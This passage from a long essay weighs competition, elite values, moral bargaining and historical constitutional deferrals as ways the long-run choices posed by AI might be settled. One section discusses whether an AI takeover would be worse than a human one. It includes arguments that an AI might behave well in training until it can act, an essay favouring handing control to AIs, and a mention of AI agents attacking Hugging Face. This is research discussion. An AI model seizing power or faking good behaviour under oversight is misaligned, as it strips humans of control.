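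Rapid change probably protects some traits more than others. A new technology can make a particular kind of army or factory obsolete, and selection then starts again. But a general willingness to take risks, or to reinvest everything, could be an advantage under one technology after another.

### Values with a built-in advantage

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, argued in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* that people often confuse two problems. One is the kind found in an arms race, where both sides would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else. Both have a reason to agree to end the race, and the hard part is making promises that the other side can trust. He is fairly optimistic about solving problems like this, partly because better technology may make commitments more reliable.

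The harder problem is that some values might win even if everybody bargained well. Carlsmith's extreme case is a value system he calls "locust-like", whose holders want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose burning up a galaxy lets a ship reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something else would refuse, but the locusts would burn it. They wouldn't agree to stop, because burning galaxies is what they want.

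The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, and the nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away. Over such distances, a 1% advantage in speed could be decisive. At close to the speed of light, the faster ship gains about a year on its rival every century, so a rival that left ten years earlier would stay ahead for only about 1,000 years. But if every ship can get very close to the speed of light using few resources, burning a galaxy for extra speed gains almost nothing.

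Much also depends on whether settled places are easy to defend. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance of this at about 80%, and estimated that letting locusts do as they like would therefore lose about 20% of the future's value. The commenter seems to assume that locusts do no harm if settled places are easy to defend. But locusts could still reach unclaimed galaxies first and, like any first arrivals, keep them.

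Nobody seems to hold pure locust values, but milder competitive disadvantages are common. Carlsmith lists several that a good agent may face. It may refuse to lie, steal, or use a strategy that causes suffering. It may have fragile humans to protect. It may stop to ask whether its plans are wrong while a less reflective rival goes ahead. It may also spend effort making sure its successors share its values.

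Checking successors could slow a company down a lot. Suppose a company could build a new generation of AI every six months, but a careful company spends another two months checking that each generation still has the right goals. In two years the careful company would get through three generations and its rival four. Two months is also the shorter of the waiting periods Amodei wants the law to require. If every company had to wait that long, the careful ones would lose nothing by checking.

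Carlsmith allows that a world of locusts could have some value. They would have to be intelligent to build spaceships, and if every sufficiently intelligent mind is conscious, their world would contain a great deal of consciousness. He is less hopeful about pleasure and kindness. He thinks the best futures would probably need some limits on competition, despite the dangers of giving anyone the power to impose them.

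### Copying a competitor's strategy

The main reply to this argument is that good people can copy whatever works for everyone else. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano imagines an AI with bad goals that controls 1% of the world's resources, while humans control the other 99%. If the humans are divided into 99 equal groups, each as good as the AI at gaining influence, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as the AI. Humans would then have 99% of the influence over the future. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor.

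The assumption is that people with good values can copy any competitor's strategy and so have no built-in disadvantage. Carlsmith illustrates it with someone who wants to maximise happiness and a machine that wants to maximise paperclips. Both should gather resources in the same way, and they need to act differently only at the end, when they decide what to make. In Price's equation, the covariance between values and growth would then be zero. Each of Carlsmith's disadvantages is a reason the covariance might not be zero.

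A group with a small competitive disadvantage can still keep a large share of resources. Suppose two groups start with equal resources, but one refuses some profitable strategies, so its growth rate is 5% lower than the other's. When the faster group has grown to 1,000 times its original size, the slower group still holds about 41% of their combined resources. Its share is still a third when the faster group has grown to a million times its original size. The strategy-stealing assumption can therefore be somewhat false without good values disappearing, provided that growth eventually stops.

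Even if the assumption is exactly true, it implies only that people keep the share of resources they start with. If those who would use space well hold 1% of the world's resources when the competition begins, they will hold about 1% when it ends. The assumption is a reason not to worry about gradual selection after advanced AI arrives, but it doesn't address the elections, promotions and races that decide who holds the resources at the start.

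The plan also works only if the competition ends, because a group that copies the locusts forever behaves no differently from them. Assadi describes groups that compete hard in the short run and turn to their real aims once they are safe from attack, an argument he traces to Carl Shulman in 2012. He compares their eventual safety with that of hunter-gatherers on remote islands, such as the Andamans, whom farmers couldn't reach without good enough ships. But a group might compete for so long that it forgets its real aims.

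### Whether patience wins

Selection might even favour good values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers the argument that altruists will save more than other people, because they care about those who will live later and want to leave them more. Savings grow, so altruists would own an increasing share of the world. They might also choose to have more children for the same reason.

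Suppose investments return 5% a year. Altruists reinvest 90% of the return and everyone else reinvests half, so altruists' wealth grows by 4.5% a year and everyone else's by 2.5%. If altruists started with 1% of all wealth, they would own half of it after about 240 years. If investments doubled in value every year, altruists would reach half in about 19 years.

Forethought doesn't think a good future is likely just because competition may favour patient values. Patient people can pursue any goal, including a religious empire or a private collection of galaxies, and they may be wrong about what is good. And if the major decisions are made soon and then persist, patient values won't have had time to gain influence.

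Locusts also gain on altruists by saving more, just as the factory owners who reinvest the most pull ahead. If both groups started with equal wealth and earned a 5% return, and the altruists reinvested 90% of it while spending the rest on relieving suffering now, a group that reinvested everything would hold nine tenths of the combined wealth after about 460 years. The altruists could avoid this by helping nobody until the competition was over, but many would find that hard to justify while people were suffering.

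### How long selection needs

The table gives the time a faster-growing group would need to go from holding half of all resources to holding nine tenths. The rows show how much higher its growth rate is, and the columns show how fast the slower group grows.

| Advantage in growth rate | Slower group grows 3% a year | Doubles every year | Doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% higher | 740 years | 32 years | 2.6 years |
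| 50% higher | 150 years | 6 years | 6 months |
| Twice as high | 74 years | 3 years | 3 months |

At today's growth rates, selection between whole societies takes generations, and conditions would probably change many times before it finished. It could finish within the decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe only if growth became extremely fast or careless groups had a large advantage.

Growth might also reach physical limits before a slight advantage has much effect. If one group's growth rate is 10% higher than another's, even the slower group has to become about 3.5 billion times larger before the faster group's share rises from half to nine tenths. The Earth receives one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so if energy use grew in step with the economy, an economy that already used all of that sunlight would need more than the Sun's entire output before the share reached nine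 tenths. Slight advantages therefore matter mainly for the settlement of other stars. A large advantage, such as a willingness to skip safety checks that double the time to build each new system, matters much sooner.

The speed of the transition also affects which values competition favours. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* describes a scenario in which a small lead gives one project control of the future. A rival system that was twice as capable and half the price would lose if it took 100 days longer to build. The outcome depends on who is ahead on one date, and there is no long period in which some values slowly outgrow others. In a second scenario, billions of AI agents come to dominate the economy over several decades, and the future reflects the values of the agents that become most popular because they are cheap and work well. If the deferred choices come due within a few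 years, the traits that win contests between people and companies matter more than whether some values slowly outgrow others.

A long wait has the opposite problem, because it allows more time for selection as well as for thought. The long reflection might last for centuries or much longer, and even the slowest case in the table takes less than eight centuries. Proposals for waiting that long need some way to stop careless groups from growing faster in the meantime.

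Bostrom points out that states which expect to fall behind their competitors may give up their distinctive values before they lose much ground. A government might cut arts subsidies or generous rights for AI systems as soon as it saw a rival's growth figures. The change would then come from inside the state and could happen within months.

### Leaving competition to machines

Christiano proposes decoupling deliberation from competition to protect people's thinking in the meantime. He worries that competition turns people into the kind who can win fights and pushes them towards whatever ideas spread most easily. Two rivals could agree to stop competing while they worked out what they wanted, but the pause would have to cover economic development as well as war, since either could give one of them an advantage later.

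Two competitors, Alice and Bob, could each let AI systems compete on their behalf by earning money, fighting if necessary and keeping them safe. The AIs would gather influence that could serve any purpose, while Alice and Bob took their time deciding how to use it. If the AIs did this well, the struggle wouldn't affect what Alice and Bob decided. People have always been able to fight first and think later, but years of fighting change them. Aligned AI might remove that effect, because people's own contribution to the struggle would soon be too small to matter.

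Decoupling depends on strategy-stealing. If an AI that serves a slow-thinking human competes worse than one that serves nobody, the human will have little left to decide about by the time they finish thinking. Decoupling also depends on alignment, because an AI that wanted to compete for its own sake would be a new rival to its owner.

Even perfect protection from interference would preserve people's conclusions but not their share of power. If Alice's AI won 90% of the resources, Alice would mostly decide the outcome, even if she and Bob had both thought carefully and without interference. Christiano also worries that if Alice and Bob bargain at a comfortable human pace while their AIs race ahead, they will miss the period when neither knows who will win and both would promise to treat each other with respect.

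Persuasion is another weak point, because Alice needs to talk to other people to think well, but the same conversations let them manipulate her, perhaps with the help of very persuasive AI. Christiano has no clean solution and doesn't expect a complete separation.

He had pictured humans deliberating for ten years or more, perhaps for a generation, but accepted that this might be unrealistic. His best guess, held with little confidence, was that some people would take years or decades to decide, under agreements that AIs had quickly negotiated to keep those people from falling far behind. He estimated that delaying the settlement of space would lose roughly a billionth of its value per year, so a 1,000-year delay would lose about a millionth.

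That figure applies when everyone waits. If one of two equal groups stopped growing for a year while the other doubled, the first group's share would fall from half to a third. The case for taking time over these choices is therefore very strong for humanity as a whole but weak for any group acting alone.

### Whether competition keeps thinking honest

The proposal assumes that people would think better without competition. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about these problems, suggested to Christiano that the opposite might be true. He argued that today's standards of reasoning came largely from the European Enlightenment, and spread because countries that held them conquered others, or because other countries copied them to avoid conquest or become as rich. Without that pressure, standards might drift. People adopt beliefs partly to signal loyalty or intelligence, so beliefs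 can change for reasons unrelated to truth. Dai thought this was already happening, and mentioned people close to him who still believed, despite his arguments, that the 2020 American election had been stolen.

Christiano agreed that competition is a useful check and that losing it is frightening, but he saw little evidence that societies get permanently stuck in bad thinking when life is safe and comfortable. He noted that many cases of serious decline involved violence or insecure property. Dai replied that nobody can have direct evidence of permanent decline, because nobody can see the far future.

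Dai thought failures of deliberation would probably reduce the future's potential value by more than half. Christiano guessed that easy failures, meaning those the wisest people alive today could avoid, would reduce it by about 10%, and hard ones by another 10%. He thought competition might halve the loss from easy failures but do little about most of the hard ones.

Christiano's figures imply that competition would save only about 5% of the future's value by correcting mistakes in people's thinking. A world that lost more than that to careless or locust-like values would do better to restrain competition. Dai's figures imply that the benefit could be several times larger, if competition corrects a similar share of the mistakes. Neither derived these figures from data, so they are useful mainly for showing what the disagreement depends on.

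Christiano's greatest worry about the easy failures was that people would use AI to make their mistakes permanent. Someone might fall for a bad idea and tell an AI to hold them to it forever. He favoured restricting some of these binding commitments, which would reduce the harm without relying on competition to eliminate whoever made the mistake.

Hanson worries about drift in values as well as in beliefs. In *the past and future of good and evil*, on Overcoming Bias, he suggests that selection between cultures has been weak for the last few centuries, and that wealth, health and peace have let people drift back towards the moral preferences of foragers. On this view, competition used to correct cultures that went wrong. But his account implies that some of what people value about modern life exists because competition eased, so those who value it have less reason to want the pressure back.

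Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, goes further and argues that competition made people kind. A group whose members help each other can defeat individuals who fight alone, so affection, a sense of justice and anger at cheats helped people compete. He also doubts that hard competition makes everything alike. Plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet there are many kinds, partly because when one species becomes common, others can gain by specialising against it.

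Millidge says this works only under certain conditions, including roughly equal power and repeated dealings between parties who remember each other. In a standard example from game theory, two people each gain 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while a cheat who meets a cooperator gains 5 and leaves the other with nothing. If victims never cooperate again after being cheated, cooperating brings a larger total gain than cheating as long as the chance of another meeting is more than one half. But if one party is so strong that the victim has to keep cooperating, the strong party gains 5 every time by cheating and only 3 by cooperating.

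People cooperate with others who can help or harm them, but according to Forethought they also slaughter some 200 million chickens a day. If AI makes a few companies or states much stronger than everybody else, competition might still make them considerate towards one another, but it would give them little reason to be considerate towards people with nothing to offer.

Christiano would keep some kinds of competition and restrain others. For example, he would much rather states competed to be good places to live than fought wars. Competition for residents works because people can move and because states want their work and taxes, which machines might one day supply instead.

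## Whether the winners would decide well anyway

People who win power could differ from everyone else and still settle the deferred AI choices well, if advice, wealth and bargaining made up for the difference. Premise 5 is that these remedies would not be enough. The more the winners differ from other people, the more the remedies would have to correct. Researchers have measured such differences in a few groups that powerful people tend to come from.

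### How elites differ from other people

*The Distributional Preferences of an Elite* (2015), by Fisman, Jakiela and colleagues, studied about 200 students at Yale Law School, which has educated two presidents and several Supreme Court justices. Each student made 50 decisions about dividing money with a stranger. The exchange rate varied, so giving up $10 might bring the stranger $30 in one decision and $3 in another. People who care most about the total give up more when giving is cheap. People who care most about equality give up more when giving is expensive, because that keeps the two amounts close.

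About 80% of the Yale students leaned towards a larger total over a more equal split, compared with about half of a broad sample of roughly 1,000 American adults. The students also put more weight on their own share. These choices seem to reflect lasting preferences, since the students who leaned towards equality were more likely to go on to work for non-profits.

A gap of this size affects group decisions more than individual ones. A committee of nine people drawn at random from the broad sample would have a majority for the larger total about half the time, compared with 98% of the time for one drawn from the Yale students. Sharing power among more people therefore does little to give other views influence if those people all come from the same elite.

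In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2019) surveyed more than 600 technology entrepreneurs and compared them with ordinary voters and campaign donors. The entrepreneurs supported redistribution, free trade and liberal social policies but opposed regulating business, a combination rare among other rich Americans. Computer science students at Stanford already differed from biology students in a similar way, which suggests that the pattern comes partly from who enters the industry. If the heads of AI companies hold these views, they may be willing to share the money AI makes but unwilling to let anyone else control how they build it.

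The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared the views of 5,410 American adults with those of 1,013 experts who had written for or spoken at AI conferences. It found that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public, and 76% expected to benefit personally, compared with 24%. Among the experts, 63% of the men and 36% of the women expected a positive effect on the country. More than half of each group wanted more control over AI in their own lives and worried that the government would regulate it too little.

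These studies can't show that the elites were wrong. A preference for the larger total might be right for dividing up galaxies but terrible for people who would end up with nothing. AI experts know more about the technology than the public does, but they also have careers in it, and we can't tell from a survey which explains their optimism. The studies didn't measure whether participants would change their minds when given a good argument or listen to people they disliked, which is closer to what advocates of deferral mean by wisdom. All the participants were in the United States, and few held much power.

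### Better advice

Some of these differences are about facts. Pew found that 64% of the public but 39% of the experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country, and a reliable superintelligent adviser could narrow that gap. It would have more trouble changing the law students' choices, because they could know exactly how each choice affected the stranger and still prefer the larger total.

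In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advice to be extremely plentiful. Each person might run billions of simulations of their own thinking, each covering millions of years of reflection. But people would still have to want this advice. Officials often pick advisers who share their ideology, and a ruler could similarly use an AI only to carry out aims he already had.

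Many people would also reject the answer that long reflection would lead them to. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner may suspect that, after years of ethical reflection, they would spend the money on strangers who needed it more, but few would skip the present for that reason. An argument that would persuade a person after a million years of thought may also not persuade them in an afternoon. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare explaining such an argument to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

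Advice that people accept only on these terms would make rulers better at getting what they already wanted. It would prevent many accidents, which matters a great deal if most of the harm rulers do is accidental, but it would not make rulers care about anyone they didn't already care about.

### Great wealth and generosity

Rulers who care only slightly about other people might still be generous if they were rich enough. Suppose a person's satisfaction from spending on themselves rises with the logarithm of the amount, so that each doubling adds the same satisfaction, while their satisfaction from giving is proportional to the gift. They will spend up to a fixed amount on themselves and give away the rest. If that amount is $10 million, a person with $10 million gives nothing and a person with $1 billion gives away 99%. Those who control an AI economy might be millions of times richer than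 people are today.

The prediction fails if a selfish want also grows in proportion to resources. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, collect galaxies for their own sake, or insist on a larger monument than a rival's. A person with two such wants will put everything beyond their ordinary spending toward the stronger one, even if it is only slightly stronger.

Today's billionaires don't behave as the simple model predicts. Forethought puts their combined wealth at around $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% real return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This may understate their eventual giving, because some plan to leave their fortunes to charity. But they can't be spending most of the other 94% on luxuries either. Much of it stays invested under their control, and a wish to keep control is a bad sign in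 someone who may have to decide who owns space.

Whether 6% would be enough depends on the aim. Six per cent of the 10 billion reachable galaxies is 600 million, far more than it would take to keep everyone alive today healthy and comfortable. But on moral views that hold that twice the resources can do twice the good, a world that used only 6% for good ends would lose 94% of what it could have achieved.

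### Whether reflection leads to agreement

Generous people can still be wrong about what is good. If careful thought eventually led everyone to the same values, they would be less likely to stay wrong, and even a dictator might decide well. Moorhouse and MacAskill found that a surprising number of people who read their drafts believed this would happen, but they themselves think it unlikely, even under good conditions.

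People agree today that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these things are useful for almost any purpose. A person who thinks pleasure is all that matters and one who thinks people should get what they want will both build hospitals. Once everyone is healthy, the first may want to turn minds towards undifferentiated bliss, which the second would see as a loss, because such minds would hardly want anything. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this with two people who set off from the same spot and must still be close after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

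Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after intense pressure from the federal government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Much moral progress happened because mistreated groups protested and organised. Animals can't do that, and companies could design digital minds that never complain.

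The rest of the argument depends on whether objective moral truths exist. If they do (moral realism), careful thinkers might all discover them, but Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the truths to seem strange, even alien, to most people. According to internalism, nobody can sincerely believe an act is wrong without feeling some motivation to avoid it. People who expected a moral truth to require sacrifices might then prefer not to learn it, much as some avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. According to the rival theory, externalism, a person can accept a moral claim and feel no motivation to act on it, so the whole world could agree on what was right without changing how it acts.

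If there are no objective moral truths (anti-realism), people have no outside fact to lead them to the same answer. Each person could ask what an idealised version of themselves would want, but they would first have to decide how much weight to give their intuitions and how far they were willing to move from their present views. Even two people who both came to believe in maximising pleasure would need to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. If they had a 90% chance of agreeing on each of 20 such questions, and the questions were independent, they would have only a 12% chance of agreeing on all of them.

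How much that matters depends on how much value a single disagreement could lose. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that the best futures are a narrow target, so a mistake on one question can lose most of the possible value. Someone who thinks that any free, rich and happy society would be close to the best possible needs much less agreement. A commenter on *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* is also more hopeful, and thinks that human brains are very similar and that moral views have already moved closer together. The commenter also thinks that selfish preferences are mostly about a person's own life, so people who disagreed could live in different ways in a universe with so much to share.

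### Bargains between people who disagree

Moorhouse and MacAskill think a very good future is most likely to come about through what philosophers call moral trade, in which people with different values make bargains that serve both sides. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar society, and a small group wants as much happiness as possible anywhere in the universe. The majority could take the Milky Way and the small group every other galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. On a smaller scale, someone might agree to recycle if a neighbour stops littering.

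Trade could also protect beings that have nothing to trade. Suppose a majority owns 95% of all digital workers and doesn't care how they feel, while a minority that does care owns the other 5%. Treating the workers well costs 2% of what they produce. Without trade, only the minority's workers have good lives. With trade, the minority can pay for all the workers to be treated well, which takes 2% of all output, and keep 3% for other purposes.

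Groups that want the same resources for incompatible ends have less to trade. Two religions that each want the galaxies to worship their own god can offer each other little, but either could make a good deal with an environmentalist who wants to preserve particular places. If the right values can always be better fulfilled with more resources, the people who hold them would probably end up with little more than they started with.

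Bargaining also requires that some of the people taking part have good values. If one person in 100 holds the right values, ten randomly chosen holders of power have about a 10% chance of including such a person, and 1,000 almost certainly include one. If only one in a million does, it takes about 700,000 people to reach an even chance. When a few people from the same elite hold power, they could bargain in good faith and still leave out the values that mattered most. Majority voting has a different weakness, because the majority may ban something that it merely finds odd but a minority values highly.

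Threats could do more damage than missed trades. In the digital workers example, the minority's concern helps the workers only while the majority is willing to sell good treatment. An owner could instead threaten to make workers suffer unless the minority paid, and might demand nearly all of the minority's resources. People with good values are probably less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they have even if nobody carried out a threat.

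If people did carry out threats, the harm could be enormous. Suppose a unit of resources spent on causing suffering does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. Spending 1% of all resources on suffering would then outweigh the good done by the other 99%. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make contracts unbreakable, which would help honest traders but presumably also make threats more believable. They admit that they have not studied the problem closely. Little public research exists, partly because learning about threats may make people more likely to use them.

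Considerations like these led MacAskill to raise his estimate of the future's expected value if humanity survives. He had once put it at less than 1% of what it could be, then moved to nearly 10%, and then settled on 5% to 10%.

### One ruler with excellent advice

*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* argues the opposite, that one person in full control of artificial superintelligence (ASI) might do better than many. The essay claims that past rulers were cruel mainly because they were afraid, greedy or misinformed. Kings could face torture and the death of their families if they were overthrown, so they struck first. Leopold II wanted rubber from the Congo. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, and slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years.

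A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have none of these problems. Nobody could overthrow him, making his subjects rich would cost him almost nothing, and he could get the truth by asking for it. The author thinks secure power "probably purifies", because most people care at least a little about others, and decades or centuries of safety, criticism and honest advice would make such a ruler better. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90% to 99%, and the chance of a very bad one at 1% to 10%.

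He offers this as a guess, and the historical evidence behind it is thin. He says everything he knows about his main example, the treatment of Russian serfs, comes from asking AI models. In the laboratory, honest leaders behaved worse the longer they exercised power, though they also had constant opportunities to take money.

The figure for very bad outcomes is at least plausible. A commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* guesses that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy when under no outside pressure. If sadism correlated at 0.2 with success in a contest among 1,000 people, the contest formula would put the chance that the winner is such a person at about 4%. At a correlation of 0.4, the chance would be about 13%.

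*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* considers the coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) of a ruler who its author thinks has done terrible things. A person's CEV is roughly what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. But a ruler's ideal conclusions affect the world only if he goes through that process and then acts on them. Indifference is also much more common than sadism, and a ruler who cares about his own people but never thinks about animals or digital minds could cause immense suffering without wanting any.

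In the debate *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey*, a critic doubts that the ruler would ever start reflecting. People often work on themselves because something in their lives has gone wrong, and a superintelligence could supply endless distractions. The critic imagines a three-year-old who gets whatever they ask for and faces difficulty only when they ask for it. The AI would also influence where any reflection led, since it could make a ruler feel more fulfilled through Confucianism, Christianity or an ideology it invented.

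More time doesn't solve this problem. Suppose that each year the ruler has a 1% chance of beginning an honest inquiry into his values and a 3% chance of doing something that rules it out for good, such as altering his own mind to be content. He will then begin the inquiry in only a quarter of cases, even if he rules for a million years. A commenter on *Alignment to evil* points out that a dictator's concern for others might shrink over time, and that even if it grew, he might not keep other people alive long enough to benefit.

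The essay's author replied that the ruler need not reflect at all. If he wishes people slightly more good than harm, he can tell his AI to make their lives better and leave the details to it. This is a good argument about health and comfort, but it is much weaker for the deferred choices, because a ruler who has never thought about digital minds may not realise that he is deciding anything about them.

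Whether many rulers would do better than one depends on what the right values require. Suppose again that 1% of people hold them. If more resources are always better by those values, one random ruler has a 1% chance of devoting everything to them, while 1,000 random people sharing power would devote about 1% of everything to them. Without trade, the expected result is the same. If the right values need only a small share of resources, the 1,000 people would almost always satisfy them, while the single ruler would fail 99 times in 100. Trade would improve the group's result, and threats would make it worse.

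The number of powers also affects the risk of war. If ten powers each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a ruinous war in any year, the chance of at least one such war within a century would be 63%. The essay's author thinks that AI able to invent new weapons is too dangerous for many people to control. His opponent in the debate replied that defences improve along with weapons, and considered an all-powerful ruler the more certain danger. Both would rather avoid the choice between these dangers, either by not building superintelligence or by building one with good values of its own.

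### Whether an AI takeover would be better or worse

A superintelligence with good values of its own might not need a human ruler. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025), which Davidson describes as a rough note, compares a person who uses AI to seize the world with an AI that seizes it for itself. Davidson first argues that today's AI systems seem nicer than most people. Evolution rewarded humans for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, while developers reward AI systems for being kind and honest and can monitor them much more closely than a society monitors its members.

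But a takeover would itself be evidence about the AI's values. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that AI takes over in 5% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones. After a takeover, the odds that alignment was hard would be ten to one, so the AI in charge would probably not be one of the nice ones. Davidson accepts this, but he thinks a takeover mostly shows that developers failed to make the AI accept human control. They might have succeeded at the separate task of making it care about good things, since an AI with good aims could still want power in order to achieve them.

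The person who seized the world would not be average either. Davidson expects someone self-obsessed and possibly sadistic or vengeful, and he thinks AIs are less likely to have these traits. He concedes that such people are often cruel because cruelty is useful to them, and that a ruler who already had everything would have less use for it. His original post, *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, said that people willing to take over are "likely dark triad" (the dark tetrad without sadism). The revised note says only that they are more likely than others to have such traits, which is closer to what the research on leaders supports.

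Davidson also expects an AI capable of taking over to avoid enormous blunders, such as mishandling threats, although a person who followed good AI advice could avoid them too. He leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover. His main doubt is that developers increasingly train AI systems on automated tasks, which reward getting things done more than kindness. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an industry moving in this direction, and they give little reason to expect later systems to be nice.

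Critics replied to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the LessWrong forum. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thought its argument was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard, and he expected the newer training methods to make alignment harder. Another critic argued that an AI clever enough to take over would behave well in training whatever its goals were, so that it could survive until it had the chance. Good behaviour so far would then be weak evidence of its goals.

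Other critics worried about extinction. They argued that hardly anyone wants to kill all humans, since most of what people want, whether love or fear, they want from other people. They added that humanity could recover from a tyrant but not from extinction. A defender of Davidson's view answered that past tyrants needed followers, and that a ruler with AI companions funnier and more loyal than any human might not bother to keep the rest of us. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives a rough estimate that about half of all people would die in an AI takeover, with a 25% chance of extinction. Even if most people survived, the AI would hold the power to settle the deferred choices.

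One commenter thought a human dictator might do most of his harm nearby, since ambitious people seldom care what happens in other galaxies. Others pointed out that many people hold strong, ugly views about how everyone should live, and that a ruler who wanted to live as long as possible would have a reason to take distant matter for himself.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should deliberately give AIs control. He thinks that if humans keep control, they will mostly ignore moral advice they dislike, and he guesses that an unguided future would be worth less than a tenth of one based on a compromise between reasonable moral views. Before a handoff, he would want strong evidence that the AIs had no hidden aims, were good at philosophy and would keep changing their minds for good reasons. They would also need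 a record of making good decisions on a smaller scale, such as in running a company.

People who ignored an AI's moral advice would presumably also ignore its advice to give up power. Bentham's Bulldog suggests ways around this. Governments could give political rights to digital minds, which would eventually outnumber humans and make nearly all decisions. Or rivals could agree to let a wise AI decide, each believing the AI would side with them. Most would be wrong, so they would have to agree before any of them learned what the AI thought.

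## What happened to past choices left for later

Advice, wealth and bargaining can improve a deferred choice only through the people who make it. Whether the intended people make it (premise 1) depends on how well laws and contracts hold up until then. Constitutions offer the longest record of such deferrals, because drafters often settle some questions and name a later body to settle the rest.

### Why constitution-makers defer

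*Deciding not to decide* (Ginsburg and Dixon, 2011) searched 981 national constitutions for clauses that raise a subject and leave the details to ordinary law. Of the 120 subjects it checked, 59% of the constitutions left at least one to later legislators. The subject most often left was who qualifies as a citizen, followed by who may sit in the legislature.

Drafters who defer a choice lose influence over it, and they usually can't supervise the people who will decide. Ginsburg and Dixon think drafters accept this because deciding at once has drawbacks too. Reaching agreement takes time and goodwill, which run short when groups distrust one another or face a deadline. In Kenya, supporters and opponents of abortion rights agreed that the constitution should regulate abortion but disagreed about the rule. When the drafters of the 2010 constitution included a rule anyway, churches campaigned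 against the whole document, which passed with 67% of the vote.

Drafters also make mistakes because they know little about the future. In the 1990s experienced politicians in Taiwan's opposition party pushed for limits on the president's power because they expected their party to do better in parliamentary elections. Less than ten years later, in 2000, the party won the presidency and had to govern under the limits it had demanded.

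Advocates of the long reflection worry mostly about mistakes, and the constitutional data give them some support. Ginsburg and Dixon found that each additional subject left to ordinary law was associated with about a 5% lower risk of the constitution being replaced, after controlling for wealth, democracy and ethnic divisions. Four such clauses would correspond to a risk about 19% lower. But politicians who trust one another may both defer more and keep their constitutions longer, so the clauses may not cause the lower risk.

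A constitution can also last while nobody makes the deferred choice. Afghanistan's 1964 constitution allowed political parties, but the law needed to create them never passed. Ginsburg and Dixon think this helped bring on the coup nine years later. By one count, Brazil's 1988 constitution required 314 new laws. Its fragmented Congress left many of them unwritten, and the president, the courts and the state governments settled some of the questions instead, which the drafters had not intended. Iraq's parliament had not passed a national oil law when Ginsburg and Dixon wrote, and the Kurdish region had claimed the right to make its own.

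In these countries the named decider failed to act and others were ready to, so nobody had to seize the power to decide. Australia's drafters guarded against such inaction by writing temporary rules for federal elections that would apply until parliament replaced them. Parliament took one year to replace some of the rules and 17 years to replace others, and the delay did little harm.

### Russia's Constituent Assembly

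When the tsar abdicated in March 1917, a Provisional Government of liberals and moderate socialists replaced him. Its ministers were unelected and thought they had no right to settle the largest questions, including the form of the state and the future of the landowners' estates. They left these to a Constituent Assembly, which all adults would elect. Some ministers also feared that soldiers from peasant families would desert if the government divided the land during the war.

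Peasants began taking over estates during the summer without waiting for the Assembly. The government had planned to hold the Assembly election on 30 September and open the first session on 13 October, but in August it moved the election to 25 November, partly to allow time to register voters. On 7 November the Bolsheviks overthrew the government. The next day they abolished the landowners' property rights without compensation and handed the estates to local peasant bodies, a policy they took largely from a rival party, the Socialist Revolutionaries. Officially this was temporary, until the Assembly made the final settlement.

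The Bolsheviks let the election go ahead and lost it. About 46 million people voted. The Socialist Revolutionaries won 324 of the 767 seats and their Ukrainian sister party won 110, giving them a combined majority. The Bolsheviks won 183 seats with 23% of the vote.

The Assembly met in Petrograd on 18 January 1918. Earlier that day troops had fired on marchers supporting it. A majority of the deputies refused to recognise the authority of the soviets, the councils of workers and soldiers through which the Bolsheviks ruled, and the Bolshevik deputies walked out. The remaining deputies continued through the night and approved the beginning of a land law. Towards dawn the guards told them to leave, and the government dissolved the Assembly.

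The Bolsheviks held power when the choices left to the Assembly came due because their support was strong near the capital. They won more than half the soldiers' votes on the two fronts nearest the capital, where a few thousand armed men could decide who ruled. The Socialist Revolutionaries' voters were spread across the countryside, and the land decree had already given them what they most wanted, so few had a reason to fight for the Assembly. Lenin argued that the election result was out of date because the Socialist Revolutionaries had split after drawing up their lists of candidates. This had some merit, but it was an argument for a new election, which the Bolsheviks never held.

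The Bolsheviks' first decision on land was close to what the Assembly would probably have chosen. The constitution they adopted in July 1918 was not, since it took the vote away from employers, private traders and clergy. From 1929 their government forced the peasants onto collective farms. A peasant in 1918 might have noticed little difference from what the Assembly would have done, but by 1930 the difference was enormous.

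### The slave trade and the year 1808

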